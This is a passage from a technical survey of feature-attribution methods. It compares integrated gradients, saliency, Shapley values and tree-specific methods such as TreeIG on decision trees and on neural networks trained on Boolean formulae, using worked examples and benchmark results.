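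The guarantee can be too weak to be useful. For the sigmoid with slope factor 1,000 on the range from 0 to 1, M is 250 and L is about 96,000, so the bound is about 48,000. The score's true maximum rate of change is 250, because with a single input completeness makes the score equal to F(x) − F(x′), which can't change faster than F does. Flips like the one in the table require a function with at least two inputs.

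Nearby inputs can get similar integrated gradients scores even if the gradient is not smooth. If the path to an input meets kinks only at isolated points, the paths to nearby inputs have almost the same gradients almost everywhere, so the scores are close too. In a ReLU network, nearby inputs risk getting very different scores only when a path runs along a kink or very near one. This is most likely when the baseline lies on the kink, as (0, 0) does here. An all-zero baseline lies on the kink of every first-layer ReLU that has no bias term.

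## Decision trees and boosted ensembles

A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a series of tests of the form "is xⱼ above c?" Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds a fixed number. Gradient boosting trains many small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs. Boosted trees are a standard choice for tables of data, such as loan applications or house prices.

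A decision tree divides the input space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and its output is constant inside each box. A boosted ensemble does the same with more, smaller boxes. The output therefore jumps at every boundary where it changes, and the results for a single threshold also apply here. Saliency is 0 for every feature except exactly on a boundary, and integrated gradients also returns 0, so a feature that decides every prediction gets the same score as one the trees never use.

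### From spikes to scores

As the sigmoid in the previous section gets steeper, its gradient narrows towards a Dirac spike but keeps the same area, which is the size of the jump. Sampling misses the spike, but a tree stores its thresholds, so a program can correct this by looking up where each spike is and adding its area directly.

Suppose a tree splits on feature j at threshold c. The path from the baseline x′ to the input x reaches the split at

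α* = (c − x′ⱼ) / (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

and the output changes there by Δ. Measured along the path, the partial derivative with respect to xⱼ is a spike of area Δ/(xⱼ − x′ⱼ). Integrated gradients multiplies this by (xⱼ − x′ⱼ), which leaves Δ. The other features get nothing from this crossing, because near it the output depends only on xⱼ. A feature's score is thus the sum of the jumps at the splits on that feature.

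For example, take a tree that scores loan applicants on income and savings, both scaled from 0 to 1. If income is below 0.5, the output is 0.3 when savings are above 0.2 and 0 otherwise. If income is above 0.5, the output is 1 when savings are above 0.8 and 0.6 otherwise. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses three splits:

| Position on path | Split | Output | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | savings | 0 → 0.3 | savings +0.3 |
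| 0.5 | income | 0.3 → 0.6 | income +0.3 |
| 0.8 | savings | 0.6 → 1 | savings +0.4 |

Income scores 0.3 and savings 0.7, while their Shapley values are nearly the reverse, at 0.65 and 0.35. Income's Shapley value is the average of two effects: raising income from 0 to 1 adds 0.6 when savings are 0 and 0.7 when savings are 1. The straight path crosses the income split when savings are 0.5, where the jump is only 0.3.

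If the savings threshold in the low-income branch were 0.7 instead of 0.2, the path would leave that branch before reaching the threshold. Income would then score 0.6 and savings 0.4, while the Shapley values would not change. The path scores therefore depend on the tree's outputs for applicants between the baseline and the real applicant.

### The TreeIG algorithm

Hentschel (2026), in *TreeIG*, turns this derivation into an algorithm. For each tree in the ensemble, it does the following:

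1. Take each split and compute α*, skipping the split if its feature has the same value in the baseline and the input.
2. Discard the split if α* is not between 0 and 1.
3. Send a point just before the crossing through the tree, and discard the split if the point does not reach it.
4. Compute the output just before and just after the crossing, and give the difference to the feature on which the tree splits.

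Adding the results over all trees gives the scores. The output after one jump is the output before the next, so the jumps add up to the total change, and completeness holds except for rounding error.

Hentschel credits the rule for isolated jumps to Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* gives a recursive version that descends each tree and cuts the path in two at each threshold the path meets. Hentschel adds tests and an open-source package for three common tree libraries. According to the package's documentation, PyPI's *TreeIG*, the exact method does not support missing values or splits on categories. For classifiers, it explains the raw score before it is converted to a probability. Hentschel leaves out random-forest classifiers, which average probabilities and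 have no such score. The same sum would still work on them, because an average of piecewise-constant probabilities is also piecewise constant.

A variant of the algorithm needs only the model's outputs. It runs the model at evenly spaced points on the path and notes each interval over which the output changes. This locates the jumps but not the features responsible, because all the features move together along the path. The variant then returns to the start of each such interval and moves one feature at a time to its value at the end. It attributes the jump to the feature whose move changes the output. With M intervals, Q jumps and p features, this takes about M + Qp model runs, or more than 29,000 for 100 jumps and 292 features.

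The variant's scores add up correctly for any M because they are the observed changes in output. A completeness gap of zero is therefore not evidence that the credit went to the right features, and users can find a warning about this on PyPI. If two crossings fall in one interval, the variant can halve the interval until they separate. But it only halves intervals where the output changed, so if the two jumps cancel exactly, it misses both crossings.

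### Tests against numerical integration

Hentschel compared the exact method with ordinary integrated gradients, with finite differences replacing the missing gradients in the latter. A finite difference is the change in the model's output between two nearby points, divided by the distance between them. On a tree with one feature and five splits, where the output rises by 1, the numerical score was 0.000 with 5 points, 1.155 with 20, 1.155 with 100 and 1.008 with 1,000.

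These errors depend on how many finite-difference windows contain each split. Suppose each window covers 1% of the path. The estimated slope is 100Δ over a window that contains a jump of size Δ, and 0 over a window that contains no jump. With 20 points, a split therefore contributes 100Δ/20 = 5Δ if a window contains it and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 points, about ten windows contain each split and each adds Δ/10, so the total is close to the correct value of Δ.

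The larger test used a boosted model of house prices in Ames, Iowa. The data's 80 features became 292 after Hentschel converted categories into yes-or-no columns. The baseline was the average house. The table gives the size of the completeness gap as a fraction of the true change in output. The exact results cover all 2,930 houses, but the numerical results cover only 100 because they took so long to compute.

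| Method | Median error | 95th percentile | Largest | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical, 20 points | 1.00 | 8.46 | 45.09 | 54 |
| Numerical, 200 points | 4.45 | 22.66 | 73.34 | 549 |
| Numerical, 1,000 points | 0.86 | 6.34 | 12.43 | 2,764 |
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0082 |

Scoring every feature 0 would give an error of exactly 1.00, so even using 1,000 points was barely better than no attribution. Hentschel writes that the 1,000-point run took about 2,700 times as long as the exact method, but the listed times imply a ratio of about 337,000.

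This is good evidence against finite differences on trees but weak evidence that the exact scores are right, since the method guarantees an error of zero however it divides the credit among the features. A simulation in the paper's appendix tests how the method divides the credit. Hentschel trained boosted trees on sin(x₁) + x₂²/2 + 3x₁x₂/4, a smooth function whose integrated gradients have a known formula. With 5 one-split trees, the correlation between the tree scores and the true scores was 0.81 for x₁ and 0.70 for x₂. With 200 trees of depth 4, it was 0.99 for both. So on an accurate tree model of a smooth function, the jumps add up to nearly the right score for each feature.

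*Regression Trees Know Calculus* (Wycoff, 2024) estimates the slope of the underlying function instead of the tree's own slope. If a function has slope g and a split halves a box of width w, the average outputs of the two halves differ by gw/2. Wycoff therefore estimates the slope as twice the difference in averages divided by w, and averages these estimates along the path. The result approaches the function's true integrated gradients as the data grow if the function is smooth, but it can be far off if the function jumps. For a step from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, a one-split tree on the range from 0 to 1 gives a slope of 2 everywhere, so the score is 2 instead of 1.

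### Mixed models and simultaneous crossings

Merrill and colleagues worked at ZestFinance, a company that builds lending models. Its models could combine boosted trees with neural networks and then convert the combined score into a rank among applicants. Explaining such a model requires accounting for both the trees' jumps, which ordinary integrated gradients misses, and the network's slopes, which are left out by a method that only adds up jumps.

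Generalized Integrated Gradients handles both by integrating the gradient between jumps and adding the jumps separately. Suppose the output is x₂ when x₁ is below 0.5 and 2x₂ when x₁ is above it, and the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The first half of the path adds 0.5 to the score for x₂. At the midpoint the output jumps from 0.5 to 1, which adds 0.5 to the score for x₁. The second half adds another 1 to the score for x₂. The final scores are 0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂, which add up to the output of 2. Ordinary integrated gradients would give 0 and 1.5.

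In one test, Merrill and colleagues added a third feature to a simple two-feature classification problem and trained boosted trees on it. The feature got essentially no credit when it was pure noise and all the credit when it was a copy of the answer. This would catch a large error, but it doesn't show whether the method divides credit properly among features that work together.

A path can also cross several thresholds at the same point. If k features cross there, 2ᵏ boxes meet at that corner, one for each combination of features before or after their thresholds. Generalized Integrated Gradients computes the Shapley value from the outputs in those boxes. In the company's own studies, at most a few crossings in a thousand involved more than one feature.

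Merrill and colleagues prove that theirs is the only method that satisfies a list of axioms, including completeness, symmetry, and a requirement that the credit depend only on the model's behaviour near the path. Another axiom requires the scores to reverse when the baseline and the input are swapped. The proof covers only jumps whose boundaries are at right angles to an axis, as in trees. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the scores are objective, but that follows only if one accepts the axioms. The Shapley value, for instance, violates one of them because it depends on outputs far from the path. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, whose three authors had all worked on the 2019 paper, says that such uniqueness claims are irrelevant to most applications.

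### One rule, two baselines

The corner rule has an awkward consequence, for example when a tree returns 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the input is (1, 1).

From the baseline (0, 0), both features cross their thresholds halfway along the path. The outputs in the four boxes that meet at that point are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so each feature's Shapley value is 1/2.

From the baseline (0, 0.1), x₂ crosses its threshold at (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.44 and x₁ crosses at 0.5. The output doesn't change when x₂ crosses, because x₁ is still too low. It jumps to 1 when x₁ crosses, so x₁ receives all the attribution.

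| Baseline | Path score, x₁ and x₂ | Shapley value | Occlusion | Completeness gap of path score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0.1) | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 0 |

A baseline of (0, 0.0001) would also give x₁ all the credit. The scores add up to 1 in every case, so the completeness check cannot detect the instability. A small change in the input can also shift all the credit. With a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ gets it for an input of (1, 1.01) and x₂ gets it for an input of (1.01, 1). Two nearly identical loan applicants could therefore receive opposite explanations for the same decision.

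This happens because the path score credits whichever feature crosses its threshold last. The order of crossing usually has no meaning outside the calculation, because an applicant's income and savings did not rise along a straight line from the baseline. If they had risen together at a steady rate, crediting the last one to cross would be reasonable.

The problem is more common with yes-or-no features. Tree libraries often put the threshold for such a feature at 0.5, so with a baseline of all zeros, every feature that changes to 1 crosses its threshold at the same point. The corner rule then returns the ordinary Shapley values, as *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* points out, but it has to handle 2ᵏ boxes for k changed features, which is more than a million when k is 20.

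With an average baseline, like the one in the Ames test, the path crosses the two thresholds at different points. If 10% of houses have one feature and 30% have another, the path to a house with both crosses the first feature's threshold at 0.44 of its length and the second's at 0.29. If the rule requires both features, the rarer one gets all the credit. The tree treats the two features identically, so the difference comes entirely from how common they are.

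Averaging the scores over many baselines reduces the instability. In the two-threshold rule, if the baselines are spread evenly over the square from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1), x₁ crosses its threshold last for half of them, so each feature's average score is 1/2. Hentschel notes that the exact method extends to such averages, because each baseline needs only its own sum of jumps. The result still depends on which baselines the user chooses.

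### Comparison with TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP is the best-known attribution method for trees. Lundberg, Erion and Lee developed it to compute exact Shapley values for tree ensembles quickly (*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, 2018). Sarpong and Commey list two versions, interventional and path-dependent. The interventional version uses the Shapley value as defined earlier. The path-dependent version needs no baseline. When it reaches a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training examples that took it.

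Hentschel compared TreeSHAP with TreeIG on the Ames model. Both ranked overall quality, living area and year built among the most important features. The paper gives the rank correlation between the two sets of feature importances as 1.00 in a figure and 0.98 in the text. Either way, the methods agree closely on importance across the whole dataset, but they could still disagree about individual houses, as they do about the applicant in the loan example. Agreement also does not prove that either method is right, because SHAP values can be uninformative on unrestricted trees (a later section covers the proof).

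TreeIG and interventional TreeSHAP must agree if the model is a sum of single-feature functions. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* proves that the standard axioms allow only one set of scores for such a model. A boosted ensemble of one-split trees has this form, so the choice between the two methods matters only when trees combine features.

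The same paper treats each of the n! feature orders in the Shapley value as a path through the input space. These paths can pass through regions with no training data. In the paper's experiment, randomised trees were trained on 600 points in two clusters, around (0, 0) and (1, 1), and predictions were explained along the diagonal between them. Shapley values and straight-path scores both gave the two features about equal credit. Adding 200 training points spread across the whole area raised the Shapley value of the first feature to as much as six times that of the second, while the straight-path scores changed much less.

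The paper favours the straight path when there is no better reason to choose, because it usually stays closer to the data. But the extra points made the model more accurate away from the diagonal, so the Shapley values changed because the model had changed. The straight path's stability would be an advantage only for a user who does not care what the model does there.

Integrating gradients can also give the Shapley value, if the path runs through probabilities instead of feature values. Each feature i independently takes its actual value with probability pᵢ and its baseline value otherwise. The model's average output is smooth in these probabilities even if the model is a tree. Integrating the gradient of this average as all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1 gives each feature's Shapley value. For the two-threshold rule with baseline (0, 0), the average output is p₁p₂, and the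 integral gives each feature 1/2.

*TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) computes gradients of this kind for a tree in time proportional to its number of leaves. It also found that Linear TreeShap, a fast algorithm for Shapley values on trees, is exact in theory but can give wrong scores when run on a computer, with a numerical error up to 10¹⁵ times larger than that of the paper's own method.

### Slanted boundaries

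Some jumps occur along slanted boundaries rather than parallel to an axis. For example, a lender might approve applicants when 3 × income + savings exceeds 2. Merrill and colleagues' proof does not extend to these jumps, and they note that different smooth approximations to the same jump can produce different attributions.

A simpler boundary shows why. Let F be 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1 and 0 otherwise, and approximate it by

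Fₖ = σ(k(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + c × sin(k(x₁ − x₂)))

where σ is the standard sigmoid and c is any fixed number. As k grows, the sine stays between −1 and 1 and the other term swamps it, so Fₖ approaches F everywhere off the boundary. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) the sine is always 0, so the outputs along the path don't depend on c at all.

The slope in the x₁ direction is proportional to 1 + c and the slope in the x₂ direction to 1 − c, so the integrated gradients scores for x₁ and x₂ approach (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. Setting c = 0 gives scores of 1/2 and 1/2, c = 1 gives 1 and 0, and c = 3 gives 2 and −1. All three pairs satisfy completeness.

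The same trick works on a boundary parallel to an axis, but there it violates the axioms by giving credit to a feature that has no effect on the output. It doesn't violate them in this way on a slanted boundary, where both features have an effect. Symmetry would still settle this case, because x₁ and x₂ play identical roles, but it doesn't settle the lender's rule. The obvious convention is c = 0, which divides the jump in proportion to each feature's weight times the distance it moves. The lender's rule then gives income 3/4 and savings 1/4 on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

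A tree approximates a slanted boundary with a staircase. If both features rise along the path, the path crosses the staircase once, on a vertical or horizontal edge, and a single feature gets credit for the whole jump. Finer steps may change which feature gets the credit, but they don't make the split approach 3/4 and 1/4. This problem did not arise in Hentschel's simulation because it used a smooth function. A boosted ensemble can spread the credit if its trees place their steps differently.

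Economists faced a related problem when dividing a joint production cost among several goods. The standard solution, Aumann-Shapley pricing, averages each good's marginal cost along the straight line from zero to the amount produced. This is the same formula as integrated gradients. Researchers applied it to telephone billing in 1978. It fails when the line runs along a kink in the cost function, as in the earlier example of the maximum of two inputs.

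Mertens avoided this problem in *The Shapley value in the non differentiable case* (1988) by averaging the derivative over small random displacements from the line. For the larger of two inputs at (1, 1), half the displacements land where x₁ is larger and half where x₂ is, so each input scores 1/2, whereas integrated gradients is undefined. Haimanko proved in *Cost sharing* (2001) that this is the only method satisfying five axioms on certain convex cost functions, and also on non-decreasing, continuous, piecewise linear functions, but neither class includes functions with jumps.

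Mertens's paper covers some functions with jumps, including majority games, in which a group wins once its votes pass a threshold. However, its uniqueness result is weaker, because it shows that only one distribution of random displacements produces a valid answer but doesn't rule out a different answer from another approach.

Random displacements also explain the corner rule in Generalized Integrated Gradients. If the path shifts slightly at random, with each feature's shift scaled to how far that feature moves, features that would have crossed their thresholds together cross in a random order. Averaging over these equally likely orders gives the Shapley value at the corner. Under the two-threshold rule, each feature gets 1/2 when the path starts at (0, 0). When it starts at (0, 0.1), the crossings are too far apart for a tiny shift to change their order, so x₁ still gets all the credit.

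## Networks trained on Boolean formulae

A Boolean formula takes one or more true-or-false inputs and gives one true-or-false output. AND is true if all its inputs are true, OR is true if at least one is, and XOR ("exclusive or") is true if exactly one of its two inputs is. NOT reverses a single input. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the four possible inputs to a two-variable formula are the corners of a square, and the 2ⁿ inputs to an n-variable formula are the corners of an n-dimensional cube.

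A Boolean formula is defined only at the corners of the input cube, where each variable is either true or false. A network trained on the formula also has values between the corners, and saliency and integrated gradients both depend on those values, which the training data don't specify.

### How the interior changes the scores

The earlier examples x₁x₂ and x₁x₂² both compute AND but get different scores from integrated gradients. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α. The partial derivatives of x₁x₂ are both α, which averages 1/2, while those of x₁x₂² are α² and 2α², which average 1/3 and 2/3. Integrated gradients therefore gives x₂ twice as much credit as x₁ in the second function, although the truth table of AND is symmetric in the two inputs.

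Ordinary network components can produce much more lopsided scores. The single unit ReLU(x₁ + 9x₂ − 9) returns 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three corners, so it also computes AND. It is flat for the first nine-tenths of the path and then has slopes of 1 in x₁ and 9 in x₂, so the integrated gradients scores are 0.1 and 0.9. Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding 9(x₁ − x₂)x₁(1 − x₁) to x₁x₂ leaves the corner values unchanged but changes the scores to 2 and −1. Completeness holds in all of these cases because it constrains only the sum of the scores.

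Occlusion and the Shapley value avoid this problem if the baseline is a corner, but they still depend on the exact outputs at the corners, which high accuracy doesn't determine. For example, the sum x₁ + 9x₂ classifies all four AND inputs correctly if outputs above 9.5 count as true. Every method gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 9. Those scores are correct for the sum, so a network can be 100% accurate on AND and still weight its two interchangeable variables very unequally.

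### AND, OR and XOR compared

Filling the interior by a fixed rule makes it easier to compare the methods themselves. The multilinear filling is the only function that matches the formula at the corners and is linear in each input when the others stay fixed. Its value at any point x is the formula's average output when each input i is independently true with probability xᵢ. The table gives the scores at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0).

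| Formula | Multilinear filling | Output, baseline → input | Saliency | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | x₁x₂ | 0 → 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| OR | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 0 → 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| XOR | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | 0 → 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

For OR, the partial derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂. At (1, 1) this gives x₁ a saliency of 0, which correctly reflects that flipping x₁ would not change the output, because x₂ alone keeps it true. The derivative averages 1/2 along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients divides the output's rise from 0 to 1 equally between the two inputs.

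For XOR, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − 2x₂, which is −1 at (1, 1), and the same holds for x₂ by symmetry. Saliency is therefore correct there, since flipping either bit changes the answer from false to true. Integrated gradients gives both inputs 0 on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the derivative is positive on the first half and negative on the second, and the halves cancel. These zeros are defensible as a division of the difference between the outputs at the two endpoints, which is also 0, but they wrongly imply that the answer depends on neither input.

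The columns match because this filling is multilinear. On a multilinear function, the slope in one input equals the change from switching that input from 0 to 1, so saliency equals occlusion for any input that is 1. Integrated gradients from the all-zero baseline equals the Shapley value, by the same averaging over probabilities that gave Shapley values for trees. Saliency and integrated gradients therefore disagree on this filling only because they measure different quantities. A trained network adds a second source of disagreement, because its interior is not multilinear.

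An all-false baseline also hides the effect of false inputs. AND is false at (1, 0) because x₂ is false. Saliency gives 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, which correctly identifies x₂. Integrated gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value all give 0 and 0 from the baseline (0, 0), because x₂ equals its baseline value. With an all-true baseline, they give 0 and −1.

The attributions also depend on which numbers encode true and false. If false is −1 and true is 1, an all-zero baseline lies at the centre of the square instead of at a corner. The multilinear extension of XOR is then (1 − x₁x₂)/2, which falls from 1/2 at the centre to 0 at (1, 1), and integrated gradients gives −1/4 to each input. The cancellation that occurs with 0 and 1 disappears, although the formula and the all-zero baseline are the same.

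### Degree of responsibility

A large-scale test needs a correct answer for every input to every formula. For this, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, used the degree of responsibility, a measure of causation. Chockler and Halpern had illustrated this measure with an election in *Responsibility and Blame*. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive and has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters have to switch sides before a supporter's vote becomes decisive, so each vote has responsibility 1/6.

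In general, an input's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that have to change before the answer depends on this one. Those other changes must not alter the answer by themselves. If no set of changes works, the responsibility is 0.

For OR at (1, 1), x₁ becomes decisive once x₂ is set to false, so k = 1 and each input has responsibility 1/2. For AND and XOR at (1, 1), each input is already decisive and has responsibility 1. Responsibility therefore equals the magnitude of saliency on AND and XOR, but matches integrated gradients on OR. It is a third meaning of importance, which neither gradient method was designed to measure.

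Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues give a fast algorithm for formulae in which each variable appears only once. It first works up from the variables and finds the fewest that have to change to flip the output of each AND, OR or other operation. It then works back down and counts how many other variables have to change before each variable can flip the formula's output by itself. In "false AND (false AND false)", the other two variables have to change first, so each variable has responsibility 1/3. For all other formulae, they searched the full truth table, which doubles in size with each added variable.

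### Random formulae with 3 to 10 variables

The experiment used ten random formulae for each number of variables from 3 to 10. One set allowed only AND and OR, and another also allowed NOT and XOR. For each formula, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues trained a ReLU network with six layers of 20 units to 100% accuracy. Every network had 12 inputs, so between two and nine of them were irrelevant to the formula. The researchers then ran each method on every possible assignment of true and false to the inputs.

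They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far each method's scores were from the true responsibilities. It compares probability distributions, so both sets of numbers have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The divergence is 0 if the distributions match and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if they do not overlap. If the true responsibilities are 1/2 and 1/2, scores of 1/3 and 2/3 have a divergence of 0.02, and scores of 1 and 0 have a divergence of 0.31.

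The comparison included B-ReX, a method that the same authors introduced. B-ReX splits the inputs into blocks and masks combinations of them to find k, here the number of other blocks it has to mask before the output depends on a given block. It gives that block a score of 1/(k + 1), then repeats the process inside the blocks that matter. The table gives the results for formulae with 10 variables, and lower values are better.

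| Method | AND and OR only | NOT and XOR also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Saliency | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |
| Gradient × input | 0.487 | 0.342 |

Integrated gradients beat saliency at all eight sizes in both sets of formulae. At 10 variables, its lead was 0.071 with only AND and OR, but allowing NOT and XOR reduced it to 0.017. The two-variable calculations may explain this drop. Saliency misses redundant inputs, which are common in formulae made of AND and OR. XOR has no such redundancy, and integrated gradients can cancel to zero on it.

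### How much the ranking shows

Ten formulae per size is a small sample. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues give B-ReX's score at 10 variables as 0.072 ± 0.012. If the other scores are about as uncertain, a lead of 0.017 at one size is weak evidence of a real difference, though the same order at every size is stronger evidence. Gradient × input has the least stable results. Its score was 0.279 at 8 variables and 0.382 at 9 with NOT and XOR allowed.

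Rescaling makes the ground truth harder to defend. At (1, 1), the responsibilities are 1 and 1 for AND but 1/2 and 1/2 for OR. Both pairs become 1/2 and 1/2 when rescaled to add up to 1, which removes the distinction between decisive and redundant inputs that responsibility was meant to capture. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. The rescaling also fails for integrated gradients on XOR, because scores of 0 and 0 cannot be scaled to add up to 1. Negative scores must be converted too, and Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues don't explain how they did this.

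Spreading credit widely can also earn a good score. Suppose a network has 12 inputs and computes the XOR of 10 of them, which is true if an odd number of those 10 are true. Those 10 always have responsibility 1, and the other two have 0. Giving all 12 inputs the same score would produce a divergence of 0.089, better than the 0.105 that integrated gradients averaged. This is an extreme case, because responsibility is less evenly spread in most random formulae. But the published results don't include such a trivial method for comparison, and Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues suggest that gradient methods benefit from spreading relevance over several inputs.

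B-ReX also has the advantage of being built to estimate responsibility, which is the quantity the test measures. Its lower divergence is evidence that it estimates responsibility well, but not that responsibility is what a user should want. Chockler, who co-wrote the paper, also helped devise the responsibility measure.

The experiment also used a third input value, "unassigned", which B-ReX uses as its mask. It follows Kleene's three-valued logic, in which "false AND unassigned" is false because the missing value cannot change the result, while XOR with an unassigned input is always unassigned. Masking either input to XOR therefore always changes the answer, whereas setting an input to false changes it only if the input was true. The published description does not make clear whether the training data included rows with unassigned values. If it did not, the networks' outputs on those rows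 are as arbitrary as their outputs anywhere else away from the corners.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also raises the earlier objection to simulated data, that the model may not follow the rule behind the data. The objection is weak here, at least for true and false inputs, because responsibility depends only on the final answers, and a network with 100% accuracy gives the same answers as the formula.

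### The 2020 study

The experiment extends *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data* (Tritscher, Ring and colleagues, 2020), which tested eight attribution methods on networks trained on Boolean functions. A project on detecting fraud in business records, which are largely categorical, motivated the study. Each of its datasets contains all 4,096 combinations of 12 Boolean features and labels the relevant features in each row, according to the University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets* page.

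Their ground truth was simpler than responsibility. A feature was relevant if it decided the value of the operation it fed into, and irrelevant otherwise. In "true AND false", only the false input is relevant. A method passed on a row if its highest-scoring features were exactly the relevant ones.

The main results of the University of Würzburg's *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) were that many methods failed even on XOR, and that accuracy fell quickly as easier formulae, such as AND and OR, grew. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues describe the second result more favourably, writing that most tools were perfect on the easier formulae. They criticise the study's treatment of redundancy, arguing that both inputs matter in "true OR true" even though neither decides the answer alone. They also object that a few hand-picked formulae could bias the results.

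They repeated the 2020 test before running their own. The table shows the share of rows on which each method picked exactly the relevant features. They give no results for integrated gradients on this test, so the table leaves it out.

| Method | AND | OR | XOR | (x₁ XOR x₂) AND (x₃ XOR x₄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 99% | 99% | 100% | 64% |
| DeepLIFT | 96% | 81% | 83% | 73% |
| Saliency | 84% | 74% | 68% | 77% |
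| Shapley values | 88% | 88% | 69% | 54% |

Saliency beat B-ReX on the most complicated of these formulae, so B-ReX's advantage depends partly on the formula and the scoring rule. Shapley values also did better than saliency on AND and OR here, but worse on the random formulae with 10 variables.

Saliency scored 68% on XOR because gradients depend on how a network behaves between the corners of the Boolean cube. Both XOR variables are relevant on every row. In the multilinear extension of XOR, the absolute gradient at each corner is 1 for those two variables and 0 for the ten irrelevant inputs, so saliency would always pick the right pair. The trained networks gave the right answer at every corner, but their gradients there led saliency to pick the wrong inputs on about a third of the rows.

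### XAI-Units

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is modelled on unit tests, the small tests that programmers write for individual pieces of software. Each test pairs a dataset with a network built to behave in one known way, such as computing AND. The package also includes networks trained on the same data, so users can see how much changes when the weights are learned instead of set by hand.

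For AND and OR, the correct scores come from comparing the input with a reference that gives the opposite output. The reference sets every variable to false if the original output is true, and to true if the original output is false. Each variable that differs from the reference gets an equal share of the change in output.

The XAI-Units ground truth sometimes differs from responsibility. When all ten inputs to an AND are true, changing any one of them changes the output, so each has responsibility 1. XAI-Units instead divides the change in output by ten, so each input gets a tenth. When three of the inputs are false, both measures give each of those three a third, ignoring sign and scale.

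Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had no error on the hand-built networks. This result is a useful check of the software but weak evidence of the methods' merits, because integrated gradients must divide the change in output equally when a network treats its inputs alike and the path starts from the same reference.

On the hand-built networks, gradient × input had an average squared error of 0.094 for AND and 3.287 for OR. Swapping true and false throughout turns one formula into the other, and every other method did about equally well on both. The gradients of the two networks evidently lack this symmetry. On trained networks, gradient × input had an error of 0.066 for both formulae.

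Integrated gradients also had errors on the trained networks, 0.044 on AND and 0.034 on OR. These errors are not small, since scoring every input zero would give an error of only about 0.09 on random AND rows. They may not come from the networks' behavior in the interior, because sampled Shapley values, which depend only on corners, had almost identical errors of 0.045 and 0.034.

The reference is a more likely cause. A random row of ten inputs is all true only once in 1,024 times, so 2,600 random training rows would contain two or three. A network could get that row badly wrong and still have a tiny average error. But the all-true row is the reference whenever AND is false, so an error there would affect nearly all the scores. The objection that models may not match their ground truth is therefore a strong one in this case.

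These results also make it harder to explain why Shapley values performed poorly in the random-formula experiment. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues say the method assumes that contributions add up and is sensitive to sampling. But the Shapley value does not assume that a model is additive, and with 12 true-or-false inputs, 4,096 runs of the model would be enough to compute it exactly for a given baseline. Since Lee and colleagues found no gap between Shapley values and integrated gradients on trained AND and OR networks, the gap in the random-formula experiment may come from its sampling or its treatment of missing values.

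XAI-Units can build a network for any formula made of AND, OR and NOT, but it provides no ground truth for general formulae because, according to Lee and colleagues, it is difficult to choose a reference. For example, with XOR at (1, 1), the opposite corner (0, 0) gives the same output, so there is no change to divide between the inputs. The corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a different output, but each differs from (1, 1) in only one input, so using either as the reference would give that input all the credit. For general formulae, the package instead measures infidelity, which checks how well the scores predict changes in output when the inputs change.

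### Ranking needed inputs above irrelevant ones

In *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) tested the methods without deciding exactly how much credit each input deserves. They required only that the inputs needed for an answer score higher than inputs known to be irrelevant. All inputs are needed when AND is true, but any one true input is enough when OR is true. Schwenke and Atzmueller therefore distinguished between the smallest sets of inputs that settle the answer and the full set that carries relevant information. A method that credits just one of two true inputs to OR finds a smallest set but not the full one.

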